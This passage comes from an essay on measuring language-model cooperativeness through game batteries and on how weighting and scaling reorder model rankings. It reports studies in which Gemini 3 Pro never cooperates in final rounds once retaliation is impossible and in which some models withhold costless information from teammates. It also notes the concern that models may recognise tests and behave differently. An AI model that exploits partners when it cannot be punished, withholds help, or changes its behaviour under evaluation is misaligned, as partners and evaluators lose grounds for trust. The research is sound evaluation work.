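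The average also doesn't show what happens in the last round, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54.1 per cent of ninth rounds and in no tenth rounds, while Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate went from 55.6 per cent in the ninth round to 56.9 per cent in the tenth. Gemini's last-round drop lowers its ten-round average by only about 5 points, but it would matter a lot to anyone making a final deal with it.

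Two models with almost the same average can also differ in how often they cooperate in the final round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 69.0 and 70.9 per cent of the time overall, but 32.2 and 58.9 per cent of the time in the final round. Each figure comes from about 90 games, so the final-round gap is too large to be chance.

### A habit of choosing high numbers

Kumar and colleagues had 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download, play six games in which players choose numbers between 0 and 10. The models had between 0.6 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The battery includes two versions of the common-pool game, one of which lets players pay to fine members of their own group.

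In the weakest-link game, each of ten players chooses an effort level and earns twice the lowest effort in the group minus their own. Everyone earns 10 if all choose 10. If one player drops to 2, the players who chose 10 lose 6 each. In the collective-risk game, ten players receive 10 tokens in each of ten rounds. They must contribute at least 100 tokens between them or face a 50 per cent chance of losing all their savings.

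Three small models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, chose high numbers in these two games and in the common-pool game:

| Game | Best number for the group | Three small models | Three larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: effort | 10 | 9.9–10.0 | 6.1–9.5 |
| Common pool: units taken | 0 | 9.5–10.0 | 4.1–5.3 |
| Collective risk: tokens contributed per round | 1 | 8.7–9.8 | 1.0–2.1 |

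The small models look the most cooperative if judged only by the weakest-link game, but they look the greediest in the common-pool game. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models don't distinguish between the games and fall back on extreme choices.

In the collective-risk game, contributions this high leave the group worse off. With ten players and ten rounds, a contribution of 1 token each per round reaches the threshold and leaves each player with 90. (Kumar and colleagues give the fair share as about 1.25, which would fit eight players.) If everyone contributes 9 per round, each ends with 10. If no one contributes, they do better on average, because they have a 50 per cent chance of keeping 100 tokens each. Counting higher contributions as more cooperative would therefore give the best score to a group that ends up worse off, on average, than one that contributes nothing.

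In another of the six games, the best choice is in the middle of the range. Players withdraw resources from a shared pool to do their part of a joint project. If all ten withdraw 6 units, the project succeeds and each earns 14. If all withdraw 10, it still succeeds but each earns only 10, and if all withdraw 5, it fails and each loses 5. Because neither larger nor smaller withdrawals are consistently more cooperative, the researcher has to score the distance from 6 instead of the amount withdrawn.

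A habit of choosing high numbers also distorts the correlations between games. Let h be the strength of this habit and κ (kappa) its effect on a result. After orientation, the reflective equation becomes

xᵢ = λη + κh + εᵢ

in games where a high number is cooperative, and

xᵢ = λη − κh + εᵢ

in games where a high number is selfish. If η and h are unrelated and every variance is 1, two games of the same kind correlate at λ² + κ², and two games of different kinds at λ² − κ².

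If a battery has ten games, five of each kind, and λ and κ are both 0.5, games of the same kind correlate at 0.50 and games of different kinds at 0. Every game responds to cooperativeness, but two unrelated traits would produce the same correlations, so a researcher would probably conclude that the battery has no general factor. The habit cancels out in the average, and cooperativeness accounts for 83 per cent of the average's variance.

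If a high number is the cooperative choice in all ten games, a habit of choosing high numbers distorts the average as much as understanding of the rules did in the earlier example. Every pair of games correlates at 0.50 and a single factor fits perfectly, but cooperativeness accounts for only 45 per cent of the average's variance. The battery with the more convincing correlations is the worse measure of the trait. Questionnaire designers face a similar problem with people who agree with every statement, so they word half of the items in the opposite direction. A researcher could do the same with games by asking some players how much to take from a pool and others how much to leave in it.

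The games also differ greatly in difficulty. By Kumar and colleagues' measure, 64 per cent of results in the weakest-link game were close to the best outcome for the group, compared with under 1 per cent in the common-pool game. An easy game and a hard one can still rank models in the same order, so this difference is compatible with a single trait. But a model's average depends heavily on which games are in the battery. Kumar and colleagues keep the six results separate as a "cooperative profile", which they use to predict how well teams of the same models work together. Given how the small models behaved, the profile is easier to defend than a single number.

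### One game at ten payoff scales

A composite score relies on each game giving a reasonably stable result. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference in the six-game battery, but changing the size of the payoffs can make a large difference. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), five commercial models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. The payoffs were penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

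In game theory, this changes nothing. Every option that was better before is still better, by the same proportion, so the expected effect on a player who cares only about the penalties is exactly zero. Few experiments with language models have such a clear prediction to test. All five models violated it:

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
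| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok 4.20 ranks last of the five models at one scale and first at another. If the prisoner's dilemma made up a third of a composite score, a change of units alone could move Grok's score by 0.21. The models responded differently, so no general correction is possible. Averaged over all five, cooperation varied by only 15 points, because increases in some models offset decreases in others.

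Within each model, the effect of scale was also about twice as large in some prompt languages as in others. Part of this difference may come from the wording, since the Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the outcomes as penalties but then instruct the model to maximise its reward. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five language versions as different prompts rather than translations of one prompt.

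The most puzzling result is how the models responded to a line telling them that they were either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative, as expected, by 21 and 22 points, and the instruction made no clear difference to GPT. Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told they were selfish, Qwen by 68 points.

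The instruction changes the agent itself, so this is a rough version of the experiment that correlations cannot replace. If the instruction makes a model more cooperative in general, and the prisoner's dilemma measures cooperativeness, the model's cooperation rate should rise. For Qwen and Grok, at least one of these assumptions is wrong. One possible explanation is that the prompt describes a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect might be one who talks to the police. Han and colleagues didn't test this, and it wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini change direction with the size of the penalties.

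Every model in the experiment received one of these two instructions, so the rates in the table don't show how the models play by default. But the table does show that a rate can differ widely from one scale to another, and a researcher can measure the difference by running each game at several scales.

### Helping that costs nothing

In most of the games considered so far, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff or puts it at risk. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a game in which helping others doesn't lower the helper's payoff. Ten copies of a model each had tasks that required four pieces of information, most of them held by other copies. They could request or send any piece at no charge, and a sender kept its own copy. The instructions told them to maximise the revenue of the whole group.

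A simple program that always asks, always sends and always submits finished work completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 completed 17 per cent as many, while the less capable o3-mini completed 50 per cent as many. Across the eight models tested, all from 2025, general capability had almost no correlation with performance (0.16), although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

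To separate unwillingness from inability, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests, a model only had to answer them. When the system answered all requests, a model only had to ask for the right pieces and submit its tasks. The figures are percentages of what the simple program achieved:

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
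|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had fairly similar scores under the normal rules, but for different reasons. GPT-5-mini did well once it no longer had to share, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash was mostly willing to help and did well once it no longer had to ask. Judged by a single score, the two models would look about equally uncooperative.

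Yadav and colleagues interpret low scores with automated requests as withholding. This fits GPT-5-mini, which answered only 45 per cent of requests under the normal rules. It fits o3-mini less well, because that model answered 95 per cent of requests under the normal rules, yet its performance fell from 50 to 17 per cent when an automated system made the requests. The system requested every missing piece from every copy that held it, in every round, so o3-mini may have handled the volume of requests badly rather than withholding.

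There is other evidence that the models that shared poorly were unwilling to share. A small bonus of about 10 per cent for each truthful answer greatly improved their performance, which it could not have done if they were unable to answer. But a bonus also draws attention to sharing, so the improvement doesn't prove that the models had been holding back on purpose.

These results matter for a composite score because one might expect free help to be the easiest item in any battery. A reflective model would then predict that an agent that gives something up to help will also help when it loses nothing by it. The experiment included no dictator games, so it is not known whether the models that give generously in those games are the ones that share information here.

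### Measuring properties instead of outcomes

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that evaluators should stop relying on games like these. Simple games differ too much from real situations, while complex ones make it hard to separate cooperativeness from general reasoning. Small changes in framing affect the results, and models have probably read about the classic games during training. A model may also recognise that the game is a test and behave differently than it would in real use.

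Another objection is that current models don't pursue goals very strategically, so their cooperation may be accidental and falsely reassuring. The evidence for this dates from 2024, and newer models have weakened the objection. Gemini 3 Pro's switch from frequent cooperation to none in the final round looks strategic. But the small models that chose high numbers in three very different games show that the objection still applies to some models.

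The alternative is to study the properties that produce cooperation or conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists about two dozen, including altruism, trustworthiness, the ability to predict what others will do, and how easily other agents can exploit the agent. It lists altruism separately from preferences that value other agents' gains negatively, such as spite. It doesn't say which properties are desirable, since that depends on an agent's other properties and on where people use it. This avoids having to decide whether each property counts for or against an agent before anyone knows its effects.

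The proposal needs experiments on how each property affects the outcomes of interactions, and tests of how much of each property an agent has. In the causal-formative model, the experiments would estimate the γs, and the tests would measure each x with several different tasks. Edwards's suggestion that every facet should have its own reflective measures leads to much the same design. This design would take far more work than averaging ten games, but it would give reasons for the weights.

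The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that earlier results from this approach may lose their value if researchers define a property badly or leave out an important one. Similarly, omitting a cause from a causal-formative model distorts its coefficients.

One advantage of games is that their rules fix what each player gains and loses, so researchers can compare a model's choices with the selfish equilibrium and with the best outcome for the group. Games are also quick to run. Kumar and colleagues needed a median of 1.5 minutes for one run of all six games, compared with 10.4 minutes for one run of a team science task, and about 20 repetitions gave reliable estimates. This speed makes it practical to vary payoffs, wording and opponents, which is the only way to discover the kind of instability that Han and colleagues found.

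Studying properties also requires some games. The Cooperative AI Foundation defines altruism partly as choosing actions that benefit others but leave oneself materially worse off, which is what a dictator game measures. Tests of altruism could be just as sensitive to the size of the payoffs. The foundation also considers simulated dilemmas useful for checking predictions. If one group of agents appears trustworthy and hard to exploit in tests and another does not, the two groups should get different results when they share a common pool.

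## How weights and scaling change the ranking of agents

A researcher who wants a single cooperativeness score has to weight the games, and different weights can put different agents at the top. Rescaling a game's scores has the same effect as changing its weight, so the choice of scale can also change the ranking.

### What a weight means

Under the reflective model, weights affect only how accurately the score measures the trait. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best weight for a game is proportional to its loading divided by its error variance, λᵢ/Var(εᵢ). In the earlier battery with one loading of 0.9 and four of 0.3, the first game should count about 14 times as much as each of the others. These weights raise the trait's share of the score's variance from 54 per cent, for the plain average, to 82 per cent.

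The weights in a composite are a judgement about what matters, because there are no true weights to estimate. They also determine how much of one component makes up for a loss in another. If giving has twice the weight of restraint, an agent that loses one point on giving needs two more points on restraint to keep the same score. In *Step 5*, a training course from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Kovacic lists both meanings, importance and trade-off, and warns that no weighting scheme suits every purpose. In a causal-formative model, the weights are effects that researchers have to estimate from outcomes outside the battery.

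Equal weighting still requires the researcher to choose what to count equally. Affonso's ten cooperation games are of five types. The prisoner's dilemma makes up 40 per cent of the score if each game counts equally, but 20 per cent if each type does.

Affonso's published rates seem to follow a third rule, which weights every trial equally, since his confidence intervals match those of a plain average over trials. He lists 13 programmed opponents for the prisoner's dilemma and three that suit any game. If a frontier model met all 13 in each of the four prisoner's dilemmas and three in each of the other six games, the dilemmas would supply 52 of its 70 trials, or 74 per cent. The actual totals for these models range from 56 to 90 trials, which is roughly consistent with this estimate, but he doesn't break them down by game. "Equal weights" could therefore give the prisoner's dilemma between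 20 and 74 per cent of the score.

### Nominal weight and actual influence

A game's nominal weight is its multiplier in the formula. Its influence is how much it contributes to the differences between agents' scores. A game in which all agents behave identically has no influence, whatever its weight. Writing C for the composite, a game's share of the variance is

share of game i = wᵢ cov(xᵢ, C) / Var(C)

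and the shares add up to 1. The covariance with C includes the game's own variance and its covariances with all the other games, so a game gains influence if it varies a lot or correlates with the rest.

Suppose, for illustration, that Affonso's ten games all have a variance of 1, that games of the same type correlate at 0.8, and that games of different types don't correlate. With equal weights, influence is even more concentrated than nominal weight:

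| Type of game | Nominal weight | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Four prisoner's dilemmas | 40% | 56% |
| Three public goods games | 30% | 32% |
| Commons, restaurant and bar games | 30% | 12% |

If the researcher averages the games within each type and then weights the five types equally, each type's share is between 18 and 21 per cent.

Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, list equal variances and uncorrelated variables among the conditions for reading a weight directly as importance. Real data rarely meet these conditions. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure a variable's influence with the correlation ratio, the share of the score's variance that the variable can predict on its own. If the relationship is a straight line, this ratio is the squared correlation between the variable and the score.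 Paruolo and colleagues applied the measure to five published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that relative weights hardly ever match relative influence.

### Ten models and two rates

Affonso's data on reciprocity show how much scaling can matter. For ten language models, his main text reports how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated (reciprocation) and after its opponent had defected (forgiveness). He doesn't combine the two rates, so the last two columns of this table are calculated here from his percentages, with both rates counted as cooperative. A z-score is a model's distance from the ten-model average in standard deviations. Ranks are in brackets.

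| Model | Reciprocation | Forgiveness | Average of the two rates | Sum of z-scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 48.7 (1) | 1.14 (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7 | 4.1 | 47.9 (2) | 1.04 (3) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | 42.0 (3) | 0.19 (5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 40.2 (4) | 0.43 (4) |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 36.9 (5) | 0.07 (6) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8 | 0.4 | 31.6 (6) | −0.37 (7) |
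| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | 18.3 (7) | 1.81 (1) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5 | 6.1 | 9.3 (8) | −0.86 (8) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5 | 2.8 | 6.7 (9) | −1.46 (9) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 (10) | −1.99 (10) |

Both columns give the two rates equal nominal weight, yet LLaMA ranks seventh in one and first in the other. Reciprocation varies much more across the ten models than forgiveness does (standard deviations of 35.5 and 6.1 points), so it dominates the plain average. That average correlates at 0.99 with reciprocation and at −0.19 with forgiveness.

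Z-scores give the two rates equal influence by making one point of forgiveness worth about 5.8 points of reciprocation (35.5/6.1). This greatly helps LLaMA, the only one of the ten agents that often cooperates after a defection. LLaMA accounts for 82 per cent of the variance in forgiveness, so the scale on which it scores well depends largely on its own rate.

LLaMA's first place is hard to defend as a judgement about cooperativeness. LLaMA cooperates more often with opponents who have just defected than with those who have just cooperated, and Affonso points out that an opponent could exploit this by defecting. But the plain average is not neutral either, because forgiveness has almost no effect on it. A researcher who thinks forgiveness matters has to decide how many points of reciprocation one point of forgiveness is worth.

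### When two agents change places

Suppose that agent A leads agent B by d on one indicator and by R on the weighted average of all the others. R is negative if B is ahead there. If the first indicator has weight w and the others share the remaining 1 − w in fixed proportions, A's overall lead is

wd + (1 − w)R

This is zero when

w* = R / (R − d)

If d and R have opposite signs, w* lies between 0 and 1, and the two agents swap ranks at w*. If A is ahead on both, no weight between 0 and 1 puts B ahead.

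Claude Opus 4.6 leads LLaMA by 78.5 points on reciprocation and trails it by 17.7 on forgiveness. The reversal weight is −17.7/(−17.7 − 78.5), or 0.18. Opus is ahead if reciprocation has more than 18 per cent of the weight, and LLaMA is ahead if it has less. In terms of the exchange rate, they tie when a point of forgiveness is worth 78.5/17.7, or 4.4, points of reciprocation. This makes it easy to see what each method of scaling does:

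| Equal weights on | Points of reciprocation that one point of forgiveness is worth | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Raw percentages | 1.0 | Opus |
| Z-scores over all 25 of Affonso's models | 3.8 | Opus |
| A scale from the lowest of the ten models (0) to the highest (1) | 4.1 | Opus |
| Z-scores over the ten models | 5.8 | LLaMA |

Claude Opus 4.6 beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both rates, so it ranks higher under any positive weights. In general, A dominates B, and ranks above it under all positive weights, if A is at least as good on every indicator and better on at least one. If B leads on even one indicator, a researcher can put B ahead by giving that indicator nearly all the weight. Rescaling the indicators doesn't change dominance as long as higher values stay higher, as they do with z-scores. Among the ten models, one model dominates the other in 25 of the 45 pairs, and the order of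 the remaining 20 pairs depends on the weights.

Because Opus dominates Sonnet, no choice of weights can put Sonnet ahead on these data, but the data are too noisy to show that Opus is really more cooperative on either measure. Opus leads by only 1.1 points on reciprocation and 0.4 on forgiveness. Even if every round counts as independent, the standard errors of these differences are about 1.6 and 2.0 points, so another set of games could easily reverse either lead.

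### How one model can reorder the others

Z-scores depend on which agents are in the study, so adding or removing one agent can change the order of two others even if their behaviour stays the same. In the table, Gemini 3 Flash (0.19) is well ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash (−0.86). If LLaMA is removed and the z-scores are recalculated over the other nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.60) moves ahead of Gemini 3 Flash (−0.44), and also overtakes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

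Removing LLaMA cuts the standard deviation of forgiveness from 6.1 points to 1.9. Each point of forgiveness then counts as much in the composite score as 18.5 points of reciprocation, up from 5.8. Gemini 3 Flash leads Gemini 2.0 Flash by 71.1 points on reciprocation but trails it by 5.8 on forgiveness, so Gemini 2.0 Flash ranks higher only if a point of forgiveness counts as much as more than 12.3 points of reciprocation. Removing LLaMA therefore moves Gemini 2.0 Flash above Gemini 3 Flash.

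Adding models also changes the ranking. With z-scores over all 25 of Affonso's models, LLaMA is ninth and Claude Opus 4.6 is fifth. Ministral 14B, which isn't among the ten, comes first because it has the highest forgiveness rate, 24.1 per cent, and a moderate reciprocation rate.

A researcher can avoid the problem by fixing the scale of each measure in advance, using raw percentages, reference points from theory, or the averages of an earlier group of agents. The order of any two agents then depends only on their own results. The researcher must still decide how much a gain on one measure offsets a loss on another, but a newly released model can't change that amount.

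Even if a researcher replaces the scores with ranks, the order of two models can still depend on whether a third is included. When each model's two ranks are added up with LLaMA included, Gemini 3 Pro is slightly ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash (9.5 to 10, where lower is better). Without LLaMA, Gemini 2.0 Flash is ahead, by 8 to 8.5. Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, explains why no rule for combining ranks can avoid this entirely. Here the indicators are the voters and the models are the candidates. Suppose there are at least three models, and the rule must handle any set of rankings and put one model above another whenever every indicator does. Then either one indicator decides everything or the order of two models sometimes depends on a third.

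In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) consider the usual average over tasks a poor basis for comparing AI systems, so they propose ranking them with rules from social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences. These rules don't need a common scale, so a measure with a wide spread can't dominate the others. But they ignore the size of each lead. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.1-point lead over Gemini 3 Flash on forgiveness would count as a full rank.

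### Opponents have weights too

In games between agents, the score also depends on how much each opponent counts. If u(i, j) is what agent i earns against opponent j, and pⱼ is that opponent's share of the population, then

score of agent i = p₁u(i, 1) + p₂u(i, 2) + …

This formula has the same form as the one for a composite, with opponents in place of games, so the reversal formula also applies here. Suppose one agent earns 4 against a naive cooperator and 1 against a reciprocator, while another earns 2 against each. The first agent ranks higher if more than a third of the opponents are naive cooperators, and lower if fewer are.

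*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of weighting opponents. Six language models played a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers are tempted to undercut each other. The models played with and without arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile, such as repeated play or contracts that reward cooperation with payments between players.

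Their scores measure earnings rather than how often a model cooperates. Without any such arrangement, GPT-4o earned the least overall but would have ranked first by cooperation rate, because it was the only model that still cooperated often, about half the time in three of the four games.

The mean payoff, the simplest of the three measures, counts all combinations of the six models equally. The second measure, fitness, starts with a population in which each model has an equal share. At each of 1,000 steps, a model's share grows by a factor that depends on its current payoff, so successful models spread. The final scores are the models' payoffs against the population that remains.

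The third measure, deviation ratings, treats the choice of model as a game between users. It finds a stable pattern of choices, in which no user would gain by switching to one fixed model, then ranks models by how little a user would lose by switching to each.

The measures disagree most clearly in the public goods game with contracts. In this game, each player earns 1 if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everyone does:

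| Model | Mean payoff | Fitness | Average rank by deviation ratings (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.78 | 1.47 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1.64 | 1.50 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 1.61 | 1.46 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 1.36 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 2.7 |

Qwen3-30B has the highest mean payoff but is third on fitness. In one run that Tewolde and colleagues show in detail, it started second-best and ended second-worst. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is last on both payoff measures but ties for the best deviation rating. Tewolde and colleagues say that Claude can be "overly nice" under contracts, which usually stops being a problem once the models that occasionally defect become rare.

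These figures are rough because each combination of models played only three times. Tewolde and colleagues give a margin of error of 0.62 for Claude's mean payoff, so its last place on that measure is uncertain. The top four fitness scores are within 0.04 of one another, so their order is nearly meaningless. The rankings on mean payoff and fitness are much more alike when averaged over all four games. With contracts, for example, both measures have the same top three, and only Claude and Qwen change places.

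The right weights depend on which opponents an agent will meet in use. Equal shares would be realistic only if all six models were equally common, but Tewolde and colleagues chose them for variety and cost. Fitness is more relevant if users will switch to whichever agent earns most, because an agent that does well only against easily exploited partners loses its advantage as those partners disappear.

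Equal shares also raise or lower an agent's score according to how many similar opponents are in the study. In the example with the naive cooperator, adding two copies of the reciprocator reduces the first agent's average from 2.5 to 1.75, which is below the second agent's unchanged average of 2. Deviation ratings avoid this because copies of a model don't affect them. Tewolde and colleagues consider this useful because their two versions of Gemini might behave almost identically. A plain average over games similarly depends on how many of the games are alike, as Affonso's four prisoner's dilemmas illustrate.

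### Diverse games and stable rankings

If a battery contains near-copies of one game, the weights hardly affect the ranking, because every game ranks the agents roughly the same. Adding different kinds of games makes the score cover more of what people mean by cooperation, but it also makes the ranking depend more on the weights. Zhang and Hardt (2024) named this trade-off in their title, *Inherent Trade-offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*.

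Two agents can change places under some set of positive weights unless one dominates the other, meaning it leads on every game. If two games are unrelated, one of any two agents will lead on both half the time. With ten unrelated games, one agent will lead on all ten in only one of every 512 pairs, so almost every pair can change places. If all ten games rank the agents identically, no pair can.

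Most reversals need rather extreme weights. If ten uncorrelated games are on a common scale and equally weighted, doubling the weights of five of them gives a score that still correlates at 0.95 with the original. The correlation rises to 0.98 if each pair of games correlates at 0.2. Agents that are far apart will seldom change places, but those close together often will, including the top two. A leaderboard can therefore show fairly reliably which agents are in the top half without reliably showing which is best.

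### Ways of setting weights

Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, in *Weights as Importance in Composite Indicators*, report that a weighted average of normalised variables is by far the most common way to build an index. The weights still have to be chosen. Equal weights on a fixed scale stay the same when new agents are added, but they are easy to manipulate, because anyone who adds a fifth prisoner's dilemma gives that game more weight without appearing to.

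Experts can set the weights instead, for example by dividing 100 points among the games. This suits a composite because its weights are judgements anyway. However, experts usually think about importance, while the formula needs an exchange rate between scores. An expert who considers reciprocation and forgiveness equally important could be endorsing an exchange rate of 1, 3.8 or 5.8, and these rates rank different agents first. It is better to ask experts how large a drop in reciprocation a ten-point rise in forgiveness would offset. If experts disagree, the researcher can calculate the ranking under each expert's weights.

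Weights from a factor analysis make sense if the reflective model is right. Otherwise they are higher for games that largely duplicate each other. In the earlier example, games of the same type correlate at 0.8 and the types are unrelated, so the first principal component would put all its weight on the four prisoner's dilemmas and none on the other six games. This would happen because the battery contains more versions of the prisoner's dilemma than of any other game, not because the prisoner's dilemma is the best measure of cooperativeness.

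Data envelopment analysis also takes the weights from the data, scoring each agent with the weights that suit it best. Claude Opus 4.6 and LLaMA would both get full marks, since each comes first under some weights. This is a lenient test of whether an agent is good at anything, but it doesn't compare agents by a common standard.

A researcher can also decide how much influence each game should have and then calculate weights to match. Paruolo and colleagues discuss how far this is possible. This method addresses the gap between a game's nominal weight and its influence, but the weights depend on the variances and correlations in the sample, so adding an agent can still change the order of the others.

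### Reporting rank ranges

Since no method of setting weights is right for every purpose, a researcher can report how far each agent's rank moves as the weights vary. With two indicators, this only requires the reversal weight for each pair. With more indicators, a computer can search the permitted weights for each agent's best and worst rank. The ranges for the ten models are:

| Model | Any positive weights | Reciprocation weighted 0.25 to 0.75, raw percentages |
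|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1–3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2–4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3–10 | 3–4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3–5 | 3–4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–7 | 5–6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6–10 | 6–7 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 1–7 | 5–7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2–8 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6–9 | 9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8–10 | 10 |

The range of ranks each agent can take under any positive weights is the same for raw percentages and z-scores, because changing the scale only changes which weights produce which ranking. Considering all positive weights is a demanding test because it includes weights that almost nobody would choose. For example, Gemini 3 Flash comes last only if reciprocation has less than 0.5% of the weight. Even under such weights, neither GPT-5 Mini nor GPT-5 Nano reaches the top five, and Claude Opus 4.6 is always in the top three.

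Limiting the weights to moderate values gives a much narrower range of ranks, but what counts as moderate depends on the scale. On raw percentages, LLaMA ranks between fifth and seventh when reciprocation has between 25 and 75 per cent of the weight. On z-scores calculated across the ten models, the same limits allow any rank from first to seventh. A researcher who reports a restricted range therefore has to justify the scale as well as the limits.

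Rank ranges also do not account for sampling error. Gemini 3.1 Pro's forgiveness rate of 0.4 per cent comes from 243 rounds, so it cooperated after a defection once. Resampling the games and recalculating the ranges each time would show how much a model's position depends on a few such moves.

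## How one score can hide generosity alongside spite

A rank range shows how much an agent's position depends on the weights, but not whether an agent with a middling score behaves moderately everywhere or is very kind in some situations and destructive in others. If a battery measures both generosity and spite, an agent with a lot of each can score the same as an agent with little of either.

### Selfishness, punishment and spite

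Selfishness, punishment and spite can all lower another player's payoff, but they differ in what the player gains and in what the other has done:

| Choice | Own payoff | Other's payoff | What the other did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness: defecting against a cooperator | 5 → 7 | 5 → 1 | cooperated |
| Punishment: paying 3 to fine a stingy dictator | 10 → 7 | 27 → 0 | kept 27 of 30 points |
| Spite: paying 20 to burn a stranger's bonus | 40 → 20 | 100 → 0 | nothing |

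The selfish player harms the other player only because doing so earns money. The punisher and the spiteful player both give up money to do harm, so researchers cannot distinguish them by their payoffs alone.

The punishment example uses the rules of *Outraged AI* (2025), in which a player with 10 points can spend up to 9 of them to cut a dictator's earnings to zero. The burning example uses the rules of *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), in which each token a person spends destroys five of someone else's. The researchers designed that experiment so that people would mainly burn the money of those who seemed not to deserve it because they had looked up an answer from a language model, so it didn't test spite. Measuring spite with the same payoffs requires a target who has done nothing objectionable.

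Selfishness doesn't explain why agents withhold help they could give at no loss to themselves, as in the experiment by Yadav and colleagues. But this isn't spite as defined here either, because the agents give up nothing by withholding it.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a battery has two kinds of rounds. In generosity rounds, an agent can pay to raise a partner's payoff, and in burning rounds it can pay to lower the payoff of a partner who has done nothing to provoke it. Agent P gives in 90 per cent of the generosity rounds and burns in 80 per cent of the burning rounds. The corresponding figures for Agent Q are 55 and 45 per cent.

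Burning counts against cooperativeness, so the researcher reverses its score. P refrains from burning 20 per cent of the time and Q 55 per cent. P's average is (90 + 20)/2 = 55, and Q's is (55 + 55)/2 = 55.

With g as the percentage of giving and b as the percentage of burning, the average is

score = (g + 100 − b)/2 = 50 + (g − b)/2

The score therefore depends only on the difference between the two rates. Any agent that gives 10 percentage points more often than it burns gets 55, including an agent R that gives in 10 per cent of rounds and never burns. Changing the weights would only change which agents tie. If restraint counts twice as much as giving, P's score falls to 43, the same as that of an agent that gives in 50 per cent of rounds and burns in 60 per cent.

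The average is a reasonable measure of partners' net gain. If a gift adds 10 points to a partner's payoff and burning removes 10, a partner who plays one round of each kind gains 1 point on average from either P or Q. But if each act reduces the agent's own payoff by 2 points, P loses 3.4 points on average over the two rounds and Q loses only 2. And if P's gifts and burning fall on different partners, the gifts don't compensate the partners whose points are burned.

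Checking the correlation between giving and restraint helps only if many agents resemble P. If the two measures have equal variances and correlate at −0.8 across agents, their average has only a tenth of the variance of either one. Nearly all agents then get similar scores, and a researcher might conclude that they hardly differ. If P is the only such agent among fifty, it will barely change the correlation.

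### Multiplying the scores or taking the lowest

The geometric mean and the minimum are two common alternatives to the average that limit how far a high score can make up for a low one. The geometric mean multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, while the minimum keeps only the lower score.

| Agent | Gives | Refrains from burning | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
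| P | 90 | 20 | 55 | 42 | 20 |
| Q | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| R | 10 | 100 | 55 | 32 | 10 |

Both rules rank Q above P, but they rank R last, even though R never harms anyone. They penalise any large gap between the two scores, whether it comes from stinginess or spite. A researcher who uses one of these rules to catch spiteful agents will also mark down harmless selfish ones, sometimes more severely.

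The geometric mean assumes that equal proportional changes offset each other, so doubling one score makes up for halving the other. For P, one point of restraint is worth 4.5 points of giving (90/20), while for Q it is worth one. The geometric mean requires scores with a meaningful zero, which rules out z-scores. An agent that burns at every opportunity gets a composite score of zero, however much it gives.

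The minimum allows no compensation, which discards a lot of information. P could cut its giving from 90 to 20 per cent without changing its score. The minimum is also sensitive to noise, because it takes the lower score even when the difference is due to chance. If an agent's true rates of giving and restraint are both 55 per cent, its minimum will average about 49 per cent when the researcher plays 20 rounds of each kind. Agents with fewer rounds will therefore tend to score lower.

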